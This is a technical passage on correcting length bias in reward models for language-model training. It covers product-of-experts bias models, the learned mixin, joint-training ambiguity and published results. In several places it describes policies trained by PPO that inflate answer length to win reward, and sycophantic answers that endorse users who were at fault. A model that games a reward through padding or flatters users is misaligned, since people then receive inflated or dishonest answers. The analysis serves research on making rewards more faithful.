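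The last column applies to pairs like those in the training data. A policy can lengthen any answer, so for a policy the weight on length matters more than the correlation. Judged by that weight, both corrected models improve on the ordinary one in this example, though the least-squares version does so only slightly. If the annotators had no length bias, the logistic length model would still fit about 0.35ℓ, and the correction would only do harm.

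### When the bias model's probabilities are wrong

So far we have assumed that the length model is as accurate as length allows. If it were overconfident, with a slope of 1.2 instead of 0.79, the main model would learn q − 0.7ℓ, and the main model's correlation with quality would fall from 0.96 to 0.75. If it were underconfident, with a slope of 0.3, the main model would learn q + 0.2ℓ and still favour length. Overfitting can cause overconfidence, since developers usually train the bias model on the same pairs as the main model. Clark and colleagues warn about this but expect most bias-only models to be simple enough to avoid it.

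In 2021, Xiong and colleagues tested how much such errors matter for text classifiers. Their fact-checking model judged claims against evidence, and its bias-only partner saw only the claim. They compared the single fitted constant with the more flexible Dirichlet calibration, which fits a linear transformation of the bias-only model's log-probabilities. By their measure, the bias-only model's calibration error was 7.11 without adjustment, 6.23 with the single constant and 1.73 with Dirichlet calibration.

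On two text tests, accuracy rose as the bias-only model's probabilities improved. On a test in which the claim alone gives no clue to the answer, ordinary training reached 56.5% accuracy. The product of experts reached 62.0% with the unadjusted bias model, 63.3% after the simple adjustment and 65.9% after the flexible one. On adversarial sentence pairs, the corresponding figures were 61.2%, 68.1%, 69.1% and 70.7%. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 3.4 points on the sentence pairs, so the individual steps there are weak evidence. Dirichlet calibration also made the bias-only models more accurate, which may account for part of the gain. In image classification the improvements were inconsistent.

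Xiong and colleagues suggest that calibration matters less for images because people rarely disagree about what a picture shows. Their theorem supports this, since a method can tolerate less error when the correct labels are less certain. Annotators often disagree about which response is better, so by the same reasoning reward models should be sensitive to calibration, although Xiong and colleagues did not test any reward models.

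They also proved under what condition debiasing makes a model contradict its training data. For preference pairs, the main model ranks a pair against the annotators' majority exactly when the bias model gives the majority's choice a higher probability than the annotators do. For example, if A is slightly better than B (q = 0.1) and one standard deviation longer, annotators choose A 65% of the time. The length model predicts 69%, so the main model wrongly scores B higher by 0.19 points.

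Calibration would not have prevented this error. The length model with a slope of 0.79 is already almost perfectly calibrated, because it accurately predicts how often the longer answer wins. But its predictions don't separate the wins that come from better quality from those that come from length bias. To leave exactly q for the main model, developers would have to make the length model underconfident, with a slope of 0.5, and they can't work out that number from its calibration.

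### Joint training has no unique split

Xiong and colleagues left joint training out of their analysis because the effect of the bias model is hard to quantify in that setting. The loss depends only on r + b, the sum of the main model's reward and the bias model's. For any function h of the prompt and response, replacing r with r − h and b with b + h leaves the combined prediction and the loss unchanged. If the bias model sees only length, h can be any function of length that both models can represent. In the worked example, three pairs of main and bias models fit the annotators equally well: q + 0.5ℓ with 0, q with 0.5ℓ, and q − 0.29ℓ with 0.79ℓ. Developers keep only the main model, and these three main models rank answers differently.

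Statisticians have met the same problem in models that add a linear formula to a deep neural network. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, calls the linear part identified if moving any non-zero amount between the two parts changes the loss. This condition generally fails when the network also receives the formula's inputs. The logistic version is closest to Bradley-Terry, and the same ambiguity arises there in *findr* (2026), a method for credit-risk decisions, because either part can represent a linear effect. In a practical example from *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024), the deep network captured almost all of the linear effect that the linear part was supposed to show.

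Rügamer's remedy trains the combined model freely, then moves every linear effect of the simple part's inputs out of the network and into the formula. The predictions stay the same and the split becomes unique. In the worked example, this would give 0.9ℓ to the length model and q − 0.4ℓ to the main model, regardless of the earlier split. This convention is sensible for someone who wants to interpret the formula's coefficients, but for a developer who keeps the network and discards the formula, it reproduces the least-squares over-correction exactly. Penalties on the correlation between reward and length also settle the split by a similar convention.

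If nothing else determines how the two models split the length effect, the details of training do. In a simple version of the example, the main model has one weight for quality and one for length, the bias model has one weight for length, and both are trained by plain gradient descent on the combined loss. The two length weights receive the same gradient at every step, so they change in proportion to their learning rates. Training ends when they sum to 0.5.

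| Training | Bias model's length weight | Main model's length weight |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, equal learning rates, both start at 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Joint, bias model's learning rate 9 times higher, both start at 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Joint, equal learning rates, main model starts at 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bias model trained alone, then frozen | 0.79 | −0.29 |

Regularisation can also determine the split. If developers add a very small penalty on the square of each length weight, nine times as heavy for the main model, the bias-only model's weight settles at 0.45 and the main model's at 0.05, whatever the learning rates and starting points.

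In this example, joint training from zero leaves some of the bias in place and never over-corrects. A frozen length model still attributes some of the effect of quality to length, but in joint training the main model learns that effect, and the combined weight on length falls back to 0.5. Large networks with modern optimisers won't follow the proportional rule exactly, but they can also divide the length effect between the two models, and in many more ways. The third row is a particular concern for reward models because they start from pretrained language models. If the starting network already scores longer text higher, joint training may leave that bias in place.

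Training the bias model with an additional loss for predicting the annotators' choices on its own removes the ambiguity. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained their bias-only models with such a loss. In the example, the bias model's own loss is lowest at a slope of 0.79. The combined loss can reach its minimum at any slope because the main model adjusts, so both losses are lowest when the bias model learns 0.79ℓ and the main model learns q − 0.29ℓ. If training reaches this minimum, a joint method with a separate bias loss gives the same solution as a frozen bias model, with the same over-correction.

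### Too weak and too strong

The strength of the bias model limits what the method can do. If the bias model can't represent length, its margin carries no information about length, and the main model learns q + 0.5ℓ as in ordinary training. Training still runs without errors, so the developer may not notice that the correction had no effect.

At the other extreme, a frozen bias model that is as capable as the main model learns L, so Δr = L − Δb = 0 for every pair. The combined model fits the annotators perfectly, but the main model, which the developer keeps, has no preference between any two answers. If two identical models instead train jointly in the linear example, starting from zero with equal learning rates, each learns half of L. The main model's margin is then 0.5q + 0.25ℓ, which ranks every pair exactly as the ordinary reward model does, so its ranking is just as biased.

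Between these limits, what the main model learns depends on which parts of quality the bias model can pick up. If the bias model learns to recognise a helpful tone but can't check facts, and is then frozen, its score already accounts for tone, so the main model learns to reward correctness and little else. The combined loss would still be low. Neither the training loss nor the held-out accuracy of the combined model can show that the bias model has absorbed too much, because both depend only on the summed score.

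### When the longer answer is better

The case for removing length entirely assumes that length is not part of quality. Shen and colleagues argue that the strong correlation between reward and length contradicts human intent, because length alone should not determine whether an output is helpful and harmless. That is a good argument against a reward that follows length closely, but not for a correlation of zero. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously associate longer responses with more comprehensive ones. To the extent that this association is correct, annotators err only when they apply it to answers that are merely padded.

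The test in *Beyond Reward Hacking* shows how hard it is to tell whether length bias has been removed or over-corrected. It sampled 50 responses to each prompt, ranked them with reward models trained under increasingly strong regularisation, and computed the average length at each rank. Stronger regularisation moved shorter responses up the ranking, which the paper takes as a reduction in length bias. But the same shift would appear whether the reward changed from q + 0.5ℓ to q or from q to q − 0.4ℓ.

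Lamparth and colleagues treat length as a feature with several roles. It contributes directly to quality through comprehensiveness, but it is also associated with hedging and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They measured the link to sycophancy in 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged the writer to be at fault in all of these posts. Answers that endorsed the writer anyway were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Telling people they were wrong seems to take more words than agreeing with them, so a reward that penalizes length favors the flattering answer on such prompts. This evidence is limited because a language model decided which answers counted as endorsements, and the researchers found no reliable relation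 to length when they asked the models for a simple verdict.

The right amount of weight on length to remove therefore varies with the prompt, and even on average it may be less than the annotators' full weight. Suppose that 0.2 of the 0.5 weight in the worked example reflects detail that users want and that q leaves out. The ideal reward is then q + 0.2ℓ. The ordinary reward model overrates length by 0.3 points per standard deviation, and the frozen main model underrates it by 0.49.

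### What preference data can identify

More data would not settle how much of the length effect is bias. A second group of annotators could have no length bias but value the extra detail, so that for them quality itself is q + 0.5ℓ. They would make the same choices as the first group with the same probabilities on every pair, even though the ideal reward is q for the first group and q + 0.5ℓ for the second. Lamparth and colleagues conclude more generally that preference data alone are not enough to fully identify which features are spurious, and that doing so takes stronger assumptions or extra evidence, such as experiments that change one feature at a time or reliable labels of quality.

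Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that they can recover the unbiased part if three assumptions hold. Hidden variables must generate each prompt and response, the text must determine those variables, and an observable stand-in for the bias, such as length, must have a rich enough influence on the hidden variables it affects. The recovered part is the largest set of hidden variables independent of the stand-in, and they train the reward model on it.

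The guarantee depends on defining "bias-free" as independent of length. In the worked example, quality is correlated with length, so it doesn't meet this definition. If the two variables are jointly normal, the part of quality that is independent of length is q − 0.4ℓ. At best, a reward model built on this definition would learn the over-corrected reward again, up to scale. The theorem solves the non-uniqueness problem by assuming that anything related to length is undesirable.

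Their other result drops the stand-in and relies on differences between annotators. It assumes that each annotator's reward depends linearly on some subset of the hidden variables. Under conditions on how much the annotators vary, the method can recover the variables they all share. These shared variables match real quality if every annotator responds to all aspects of it and no spurious feature influences all of them. In the worked example, this would separate quality from length if some annotators had a weight of 0.5 on length and others had none, because only quality would be common to all of them. If every annotator leaned towards longer answers, the method would count length as part of quality. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish a spurious factor on which all annotators rely from a real one.

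## The learned mixin: varying the weight of the bias model

A plain product of experts can leave the main model biased the other way on inputs where the shortcut doesn't work, as in the earlier example of factual questions. Clark and colleagues address this with the learned mixin, which multiplies the bias model's contribution by a weight g. The ensemble learns this weight, which can vary by input.

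### Three planted shortcuts

Clark and colleagues tested the idea on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They put a token ("0", "1" or "2") at the start of the second sentence, with each token standing for one label, and made three versions of the data:

- *Indicator*: the token named the correct label 80% of the time.
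- *Excluder*: the token named the correct label only 3% of the time, as in the earlier comparison with reweighting.
- *Dependent*: the version described earlier, in which the token was right 90% of the time in four fifths of the examples and random in the rest, and a second token marked which kind of example it was.

The bias model received only the first token. The main model, a recurrent network that used attention to match words across the two sentences, received the whole input, including the second token. Each main model was tested twice, once with random first tokens and once with first tokens as informative as in training. A model that ignored the first token would score about the same on both tests.

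| Training method | Indicator: random / as in training | Excluder: random / as in training | Dependent: random / as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 / 86.5 | 68.1 / 83.6 | 63.2 / 87.9 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 / 82.7 | 70.4 / 83.3 | 69.8 / 85.5 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 / 81.3 | 77.3 / 80.4 | 71.9 / 85.0 |
| Learned mixin | 76.3 / 81.4 | 77.8 / 78.9 | 75.8 / 77.7 |
| Learned mixin with entropy penalty | 76.8 / 77.7 | 77.9 / 78.6 | 75.8 / 76.7 |
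| Ordinary, on data without the bias | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 |

The product and the learned mixin perform almost identically on the Indicator data. On the Dependent data, the product's two scores differ by 13 points and the learned mixin's by 2.

The product leaves the main model biased against the first token where the token is random and towards it where the token is reliable, and the size of each error can be calculated from the design. Over all the Dependent training examples, the token is right about 79% of the time, so a well-fitted bias model gives the label the token names a lead of 2.0 in log-odds over each of the others. Where the token is random, the correct lead is 0, so the main model has to contribute −2.0. If the sentences gave no clue, the main model alone would give the named label a probability of about 6%. Most sentence pairs do give clues, which is why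 the measured average reported earlier was 22.5%, against a neutral 33%. Where the token is reliable, the correct lead is ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.9, so the main model has to add 0.9 in the token's favour.

### How the weight works

For preference pairs, the learned mixin's formula becomes

P(A preferred) = σ(Δr + g · Δb), with g = softplus(w · h) = ln(1 + e^(w·h)).

Here h is the output of the main model's last hidden layer, from which it computes its prediction, and w is a weight vector trained with the rest of the main model. The bias model stays frozen. Softplus is always positive, so the ensemble can shrink or enlarge the bias model's margin but can't reverse it. At g = 1 the formula is the plain product of experts. As g approaches 0, the bias term vanishes and the main model trains on the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

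Training raises g on inputs where the bias model tends to be right and lowers it where the bias model tends to be wrong, because the slope of the loss with respect to g is −(1 − σ(Δr + gΔb)) · Δb. In the Dependent experiment, g settled at 0.00 where the token was random and at an average of 1.91 where it was informative. The main model therefore had no bias term to cancel on the random examples, and it gave the label named by the token an average probability of 34.5%, close to neutral. On the informative examples, g should be above 1 because the correct lead is 2.9, while the bias model's lead of 2.0 is an average over both kinds of example. Matching the correct lead would require a g of about 1.45, so the learned value was somewhat higher than needed.

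The weight g also varied sensibly on a natural task, answering questions about images. Clark and colleagues used a test set in which the usual answers to each type of question differed from those in training. The bias model's top answer to "How many" questions was 2. g was 5.61 for "How many animals?", where the correct answer was 2, and 0.17 for "How many birds?", where it was 17. Across the test data, g had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the bias model's expected accuracy.

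### The entropy penalty

The loss doesn't prevent g from going to 0 everywhere, because the ensemble fits the data just as well if the main model learns the shortcut itself and the bias model contributes nothing. Developers would then keep an ordinary, biased model. Clark and colleagues saw this on two reading tasks. The average g was 0.13 on questions about passages with added distractor sentences, where the bias model picked sentences that shared words with the question. It was 0.25 on questions about places, a category left out of training.

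Their remedy adds a term to the loss that penalises a bias component with no clear preference. The term is a constant times the entropy of the bias model's probabilities after g has rescaled them. For a preference pair, the rescaled probability of A is p = σ(g · Δb), and the entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

A larger g lowers the entropy penalty. With Δb = 1, the entropy falls from 0.69 at g = 0, where p is one half, to 0.58 at g = 1 and 0.37 at g = 2. With the penalty, the average g rose to 5.16 on the distractor test and 5.01 on the questions about places. Clark and colleagues attribute the high value on the distractor test to a very weak bias model, which gave every word in a sentence the same score and so could be scaled up a long way.

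| Test | Ordinary | Product | Learned mixin | Learned mixin with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image questions, usual answers changed | 39.2 | 39.9 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Passages with distractor sentences | 42.5 | 47.2 | 42.3 | 51.8 |
| Questions about places, left out of training | 41.2 | 44.4 | 41.2 | 47.8 |
| Questions about people, left out of training | 39.7 | 40.6 | 41.3 | 44.4 |
| Adversarial sentence pairs, BERT | 62.4 | 67.9 | 64.0 | 66.2 |

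The learned mixin helped by itself on the image questions. On the distractor test and the questions about places, it did no better than ordinary training until Clark and colleagues added the penalty. On standard passages without distractors, the penalised mixin scored 75.9, compared with 78.6 for the product and 80.6 for ordinary training.

The last row is the test most like preference pairs, and there the plain product beat both versions of the learned mixin. A finer breakdown suggests why. In some of the sentence pairs, the second sentence repeats a stretch of the first but doesn't follow from it. BERT was right on 7.9% of these with ordinary training, 8.3% with the learned mixin, 13.3% with the penalised mixin and 62.9% with the product, so the learned mixin had barely changed the model. But the product also lowered accuracy on pairs of the same form where the second sentence did follow,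 from 99.6% to 69.5%.

Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty for each experiment by looking at the test set, because they had no separate data with a similar shift. They call this an important caveat. The chosen strengths range from 0.005 to 2.0. The product has no such setting, so the comparison favours the penalised mixin. On the two reading tasks where g collapsed, the mixin's entire advantage depends on this tuning. On the image questions it doesn't, because the mixin was already 9 points ahead of the product without a penalty.

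Later researchers improved the procedure but still needed examples in which the shortcut fails. A follow-up paper, *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020), chose a strength of 0.1 using a development set from outside the training distribution, for both sentence pairs and animal photographs. *Think Twice* (2023), which tested debiasing methods on question answering, tuned the strength on one set of adversarial questions and kept it at 0.4 throughout.

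*Think Twice* also found the learned mixin very sensitive to the choice of bias model. Its bias models gave a probability of 1.0 to most of the examples marked as biased. A probability of 1.0 is an infinite margin, which no positive g can reduce, so the ensemble already predicts these examples with certainty and the main model learns nothing from them. *Think Twice* therefore rescaled the bias model's scores so that they never exceeded 0.8, which for a preference pair would cap Δb at 1.39.

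### Carrying the method over to preference pairs

Nobody appears to have published a reward model trained with a learned mixin. The method has been used only for classification and question answering, including a toxic language detector in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021). The reward-model version below is therefore derived from Clark and colleagues' formula and seems to be untested.

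A classifier reads one input, but a preference pair has two responses, listed in an arbitrary order. Swapping them must flip the sign of the combined margin, Δr + g · Δb, which happens only if g stays the same. For example, suppose Δr = 0, Δb = 1 in favor of A, and g is 2 in one order and 0.5 in the other. The ensemble would give A an 88% chance of being preferred in the first order and B a 38% chance in the second, which add up to 126% instead of 100%.

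An order-dependent g would also harm training. Reward-model code usually lists the chosen response first. If g could read both responses in that order, it could learn to be very large when the first is longer and close to 0 when the first is shorter. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the 66 pairs won by the longer response would then have almost no effect on the main model, while the other 34 would each pull it towards shorter responses with their full 0.50.

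The simplest weight with the required symmetry depends only on the prompt. Most reward models read text from left to right, so their hidden state at the end of the prompt doesn't yet contain anything about the response and is identical for A and B. With such a weight, the combined margin is

[r(x, A) + g(x) · b(x, A)] − [r(x, B) + g(x) · b(x, B)],

and the ensemble is still a Bradley-Terry model, with the single score r + g(x)b. This would fix the earlier example with explanations and facts. A g of 2.1 for explanations and 0.12 for facts turns the bias model's average lead of 0.66 into the correct leads of 1.39 and 0.08, and the main model no longer has to favour shorter factual answers.

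A weight that depends on both responses, even symmetrically, no longer gives a single total score for each response. Take three responses to one prompt, with main scores of 1.0 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, and bias scores of 0, 1 and 2. Let the weight g be 1 for the pairs A–B and B–C but 0.1 for A–C. The ensemble then prefers B to A by 0.5 and C to B by 0.5, yet A to C by 0.8. No set of scores can produce that cycle. The cycle wouldn't prevent reinforcement learning, because developers use only the main model there, and r is still one number per response. But a pair-dependent weight can also let the bias term capture quality. If g is large whenever the longer answer looks better, the bias term explains those pairs, and the main model learns mostly from pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

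Giving each response its own weight restores a single score, r(x, y) + g(x, y) · b(x, y), but the margin between two responses then depends on the bias model's zero point, which preference data don't determine. If the bias model's scores happened to lie around 5, a difference of 0.2 between two responses' weights would create a margin of about 1 point, even for responses of equal length. The weight could then act as a second reward model that reads the full text, and developers would discard whatever it learned.

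The prompt-only weight is the safest of these options, but it still has the collapse problem, which the penalty solves only in part. In the worked example, the annotators' log-odds are q + 0.5ℓ and the frozen length model has a margin of 0.79ℓ. If g is the same for all pairs, then whatever its value, the main model can learn q + (0.5 − 0.79g)ℓ, and the combined model will match the annotators exactly.

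| Weight g | Entropy at Δb = 1 | Main model's weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.63 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.58 | −0.29 |
| 2 | 0.37 | −1.08 |
| 5 | 0.04 | −3.45 |

All five rows fit the training data equally well, but only the second leaves a main model that scores quality alone. The entropy penalty keeps falling as g grows beyond its value in that row. A flexible main model can offset any increase in g by penalising length more heavily, so in this example only the end of training limits the over-correction. An average g of 5 is harmless with the very weak bias model of the distractor test, but here it would cause severe over-correction.

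The penalty also does little to revive a weight g that has already collapsed. For Δb = 1, its slope with respect to w · h is about fifty times smaller at g = 0.1 than at g = 1, so developers would have to apply it from the start. If the weights w begin at 0, g begins at ln 2, or 0.69, which happens to be close to the ideal 0.63 in this example. It wouldn't be close if the annotators had no length bias, because the ideal g would then be 0.

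A developer can't determine from the training data which row is right, so choosing the penalty strength would require preference pairs that separate length from quality, such as padded and unpadded versions of the same answer. With such pairs, the developer could set a single fixed weight on the bias model without learning g. Learning g would be worth the extra difficulty only if the reliability of length varied a lot between prompts.

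Even a perfectly fitted g measures only how well length predicts the annotators' choices on a given prompt, not how much of that prediction is bias. In the example with explanations and facts, the ensemble assigns the largest length effect to the bias model on requests for explanations. Dropping the bias model then removes the most reward for length on the prompts where users are most likely to want the extra detail.

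### Adaptive length correction

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) also lets the weight of length vary with the prompt, but it does so to adjust how much length affects the reward according to what the query requires. In the learned mixin, g is used only during training and is discarded with the bias model. With the adaptive correction, the reward can still favor longer answers to a request for a detailed explanation, but not to a request for a single fact. It is therefore closer to the prompt-dependent reward that the previous section argued for than to a reward with no length effect.

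The method isn't a product of experts. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, group it with methods that penalise the Pearson correlation between rewards and length during training. They object that this correlation measures only straight-line relations. A reward that peaked at medium length and fell equally on both sides could have zero correlation with length and still depend heavily on it.

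Li and colleagues reran the method, which they call ALBM, and the product of experts of Shen and colleagues as baselines for their own method. They trained reward models based on Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 8B on about 80,000 preference pairs. They then used each reward model to train two policies by PPO on 20,000 prompts, and tested the policies on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

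| Average accuracy over nine benchmarks | Baseline | Product of experts | ALBM | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.8 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 66.2 |
| Policy started from a Llama 3 8B model without preference training | 55.7 | 57.9 | 57.7 | 59.3 |

ALBM is 0.8 points ahead of the product of experts in the first row and 0.1 behind in the second, so there is no sign that adapting to the prompt helped. The first row's average also combines large gains and losses. ALBM scored 52.1 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, against 32.6 for the baseline. Over the other eight benchmarks, its average is 1.2 points below the baseline's, mainly because it scored 7.5 points lower in reading comprehension and 4.3 lower in coding. The product of experts shows the same pattern. Because these averages depend so much on one benchmark, they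 are weak evidence about the value of either correction.

On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, the policy trained with ALBM wrote slightly shorter answers than the baseline, averaging 722 tokens against 754. Li and colleagues' own method averaged 679. A small reduction may be appropriate for an adaptive method, because requests that call for long answers should still get them. To judge the result, we would need to know whether answers became shorter on the prompts that didn't need long ones, which an average over all requests can't show.

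These results also come from the developers of a competing method, and the data are poorly suited to a length correction. In the training pairs, the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones, at 623 tokens against 707 with the prompt included. The ordinary reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.53 with length on RM-Bench, so its tendency to score long answers higher can't simply have come from annotators who preferred them. A bias model given only length and trained on these pairs could well learn to favour shorter responses. Adding its margin during training would then push the main model towards longer answers.

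## Bias models limited by size or by what they see

A learned weight changes how much the bias model counts, but what that model learns depends on how developers keep it from learning the whole task. They can give it too few parameters to learn much beyond easy patterns, or withhold the information it would need to judge quality. Shen and colleagues, who brought the product of experts to reward models, mainly limited the bias model's size, and it is hard to tell from their results what the small model learned.

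### A small partner with noisy input

Shen and colleagues built the main model on a 7-billion-parameter language model, either LLaMA or BLOOMZ, and the bias model on a 560-million-parameter BLOOMZ. They had already fine-tuned the larger model on instructions and dialogues, while the smaller one was an ordinary pretrained model. They used the Anthropic preference data and a second set of preference pairs called rm-static. In PPO, only the main model scores the policy's answers.

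They made two further choices to limit the bias model to simple patterns. They gave it a higher learning rate, citing earlier work in which small networks with high learning rates learned coarser patterns. They also added Gaussian noise to its token embeddings, the vectors that represent words, to disrupt their meaning.

Noise of this kind doesn't change how many tokens a response has, so the bias model can still use length. It can also detect tone, formality and the density of list markers, because these are spread over the whole response. If the noise on each token is independent, averaging over 200 tokens shrinks it by a factor of about 14. A wrong date or a missing "not" sits in one or two tokens, so the noise obscures it most. The noise should therefore steer the bias model towards length, tone and formatting, and away from factual detail. How far depends on the scale of the noise, which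 Shen and colleagues don't give.

The learning rate is also uncertain. They describe the bias model as typically learning three times as fast as the main model, but they list learning rates of 8 × 10⁻⁶ for the bias model and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the main model, a ratio of 1.6. The ratio matters because they train both models only on the combined loss, which doesn't determine how the two models split the length effect. In the earlier example of joint training by plain gradient descent, a ratio of 3 would give the bias model 75% of the length effect, and a ratio of 1.6 would give it 62%. Large networks won't follow that rule exactly, but it suggests that the listed settings leave the main model with about 50% more of the bias than a ratio of 3 would.

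### What the published formula can mean

In the notation used so far, the published formula for the combined reward is

r̂(x, y) = Softmax(log r(x, y) + log b(x, y)),

and the training loss is −log σ(r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected)).

The formula doesn't work as written, because a reward model's final linear layer can output negative scores, which have no logarithm. Shen and colleagues report several negative average rewards, such as −1.008 for one BLOOMZ reward model. A softmax also turns a set of numbers into shares that add up to one, but the formula includes only one response.

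The formula makes sense if r and b stand for positive Bradley-Terry strengths (e^r and e^b in the notation of the earlier sections) and the softmax runs over the two responses of a pair. The share of the chosen response is then σ(Δr + Δb), which is the ordinary product of experts. The loss would then put these shares through the logistic function a second time. Two shares differ by at most 1, so the loss could never fall below 0.31. At Δr = 0, a pair on which the bias model has no preference would pull on the main model with 0.25, and a pair that the bias model gets wrong by 2 points would pull with only 0.14, compared with 0.50 and 0.88 under the ordinary product. The doubled version would therefore give less weight to the pairs that are supposed to correct the shortcut.

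Shen and colleagues probably added the two scores and applied the ordinary loss, since they describe the method as a product of experts and follow the joint training of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. To reproduce the results, one would have to assume this or check the code.

### Effects on the reward model

On the Anthropic evaluation data, the correlation between reward and length fell for all three base models. Alpaca is a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions.

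| Base model | Pearson, ordinary | Pearson, main model | Spearman, ordinary | Spearman, main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.393 | 0.299 | 0.387 | 0.235 |
| LLaMA | 0.277 | 0.221 | 0.263 | 0.242 |
| Alpaca | 0.177 | 0.149 | 0.179 | 0.135 |

At least three quarters of the Pearson correlation remains in every row. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of fitting a straight line, fell by 39% for BLOOMZ but only 8% for LLaMA. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may only reduce length bias, not eliminate it. Some of the remaining correlation could also be legitimate, and these figures can't separate that part from bias.

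The method has almost no effect on accuracy. The ordinary BLOOMZ reward model picked the annotators' choice in 66.9% of the Anthropic test pairs. The ablation table has two more rows, labelled "w/o PoE" (67.1%) and "w/o Input Noise" (67.5%), and no row for the complete method. These labels can't be right, because the "w/o PoE" row includes an accuracy for the bias model, which wouldn't exist without a product of experts. Most likely, "w/o" should read "with", so that the product alone reached 67.1% and the product with noise 67.5%. Either way, the largest gain is 0.6 points. On a test set of 5,000 pairs, the standard error of one such accuracy would be about 0.7 points.

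Length also helps predict the choices in the test pairs, so a model that relied on it less could easily have scored lower. Flat accuracy is therefore not a failure, but it means the case for the method depends on what happens in reinforcement learning.

### Effects on the policy

Shen and colleagues trained each policy with PPO twice, once with the ordinary reward model and once with the main model from the product. They then scored the answers with five reward models: ordinary and debiased versions built on LLaMA and on BLOOMZ, and one built on GPT-J.

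| Prompts | Policy | Length before PPO | Length, ordinary reward | Length, main model | Evaluators (of 5) scoring the main-model policy higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 | 3 |
| Anthropic | LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 | 1 |
| rm-static | BLOOMZ | 494 | 517 | 501 | 4 |
| rm-static | LLaMA | 473 | 513 | 489 | 0 |
| rm-static | Alpaca | 532 | 721 | 617 | 3 |

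Shen and colleagues don't state the unit of length. Characters fit, since a sample answer they mark as 1024 long has roughly that many. The unit can't be tokens, because they capped answers at 512 tokens and some average lengths are higher.

In all six rows, the main model removed 51% to 70% of the length that PPO had added under the ordinary reward model. During training, the policy's answer length kept rising under the ordinary reward but levelled off after a small increase under the main model. The KL penalty also held length down in both cases. In a separate test on summarising Reddit posts, summaries averaged 51 in length with the penalty and 220 without it, and GPT-4 gave the shorter ones a win rate of 58%.

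The reward scores are less favourable. Shen and colleagues write that their method raises reward while shortening answers, but the policy trained on the main model scored higher in only 11 of the 30 comparisons. For LLaMA, all five evaluators scored it lower on both sets of prompts, and the GPT-J evaluator scored it lower in all six rows. These scores are an unreliable measure of quality, because an evaluator with length bias gives a shorter answer a lower score even if it is just as good. The lower LLaMA scores therefore don't show that the answers got worse. For the same reason, the gains for BLOOMZ are more convincing than they would be if the answers had grown longer.

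The correlation between reward and length was a poor predictor of how much a policy would lengthen its answers. BLOOMZ had the strongest correlation (0.393), but its policy's answers hardly got longer, while Alpaca had the weakest (0.177) and its policy's answers grew by 176 on the Anthropic prompts.

Human annotators compared answers from the Alpaca policies, and the new policy scored 57.5% against the one trained on the ordinary reward, counting a win as 1 and a tie as one half. It scored 61.4% with the AlpacaFarm automatic judge and 59.6% with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so its preference for the new policy, which gives shorter ones, is probably not an artefact of length. The human result calls for more caution because Shen and colleagues used a limited number of samples and don't report how many. Without ties, a score of 57.5% would need about 180 comparisons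 to be two standard errors above 50%.

The new policy scored only 54.2% with human annotators against the model from which PPO started. Taken at face value, the two human scores imply that the ordinary PPO policy was slightly worse than its starting point, so the bias model may have helped mainly by keeping PPO from making the model worse.

### Length, or preferences in general

Shen and colleagues say their bias model relies mainly on length. They support this with a plot of the scores it gives to chosen and rejected responses, but their correlation table covers only the ordinary and main models. Their test of model size gives some indirect evidence for the claim.

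| Size | Accuracy of bias model | Accuracy of main model |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| 3 billion | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| 7.1 billion | 66.7% | 67.5% |

It isn't clear whether the size in the left-hand column applies to the bias model alone or to both models. It more plausibly applies to both, in which case no row tests the recommended setup, a small bias model beside a large main model. If it applied only to the bias model, the recommended setup would have done very badly, since a 560-million-parameter bias model would have lowered a seven-billion-parameter main model to 57.1%, almost ten points below ordinary training.

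Zhao and colleagues found that always choosing the longer response is right in about 58% of Anthropic test pairs. The largest bias model in the table reached 66.7%, far more than length alone can explain, so it had learned a good deal about what annotators like. At every size, the bias model came within a point of the main model. If the noise had destroyed most of the meaning, the largest bias model should have scored nearer 58%, so either the noise was weak or Shen and colleagues switched it off for testing.

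The smallest bias model, the size they recommend, scored 56.4%, slightly below what a perfect length counter would get. It could be a rough length detector or a weak judge of general quality. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these, but splitting the test pairs by whether the annotator preferred the longer or the shorter response would. A pure length scorer would be right on every pair in the first group and wrong on every pair in the second, whereas a weak judge of quality would be right somewhat more than half the time on both. Correlating the bias model's scores with length would be another quick check.

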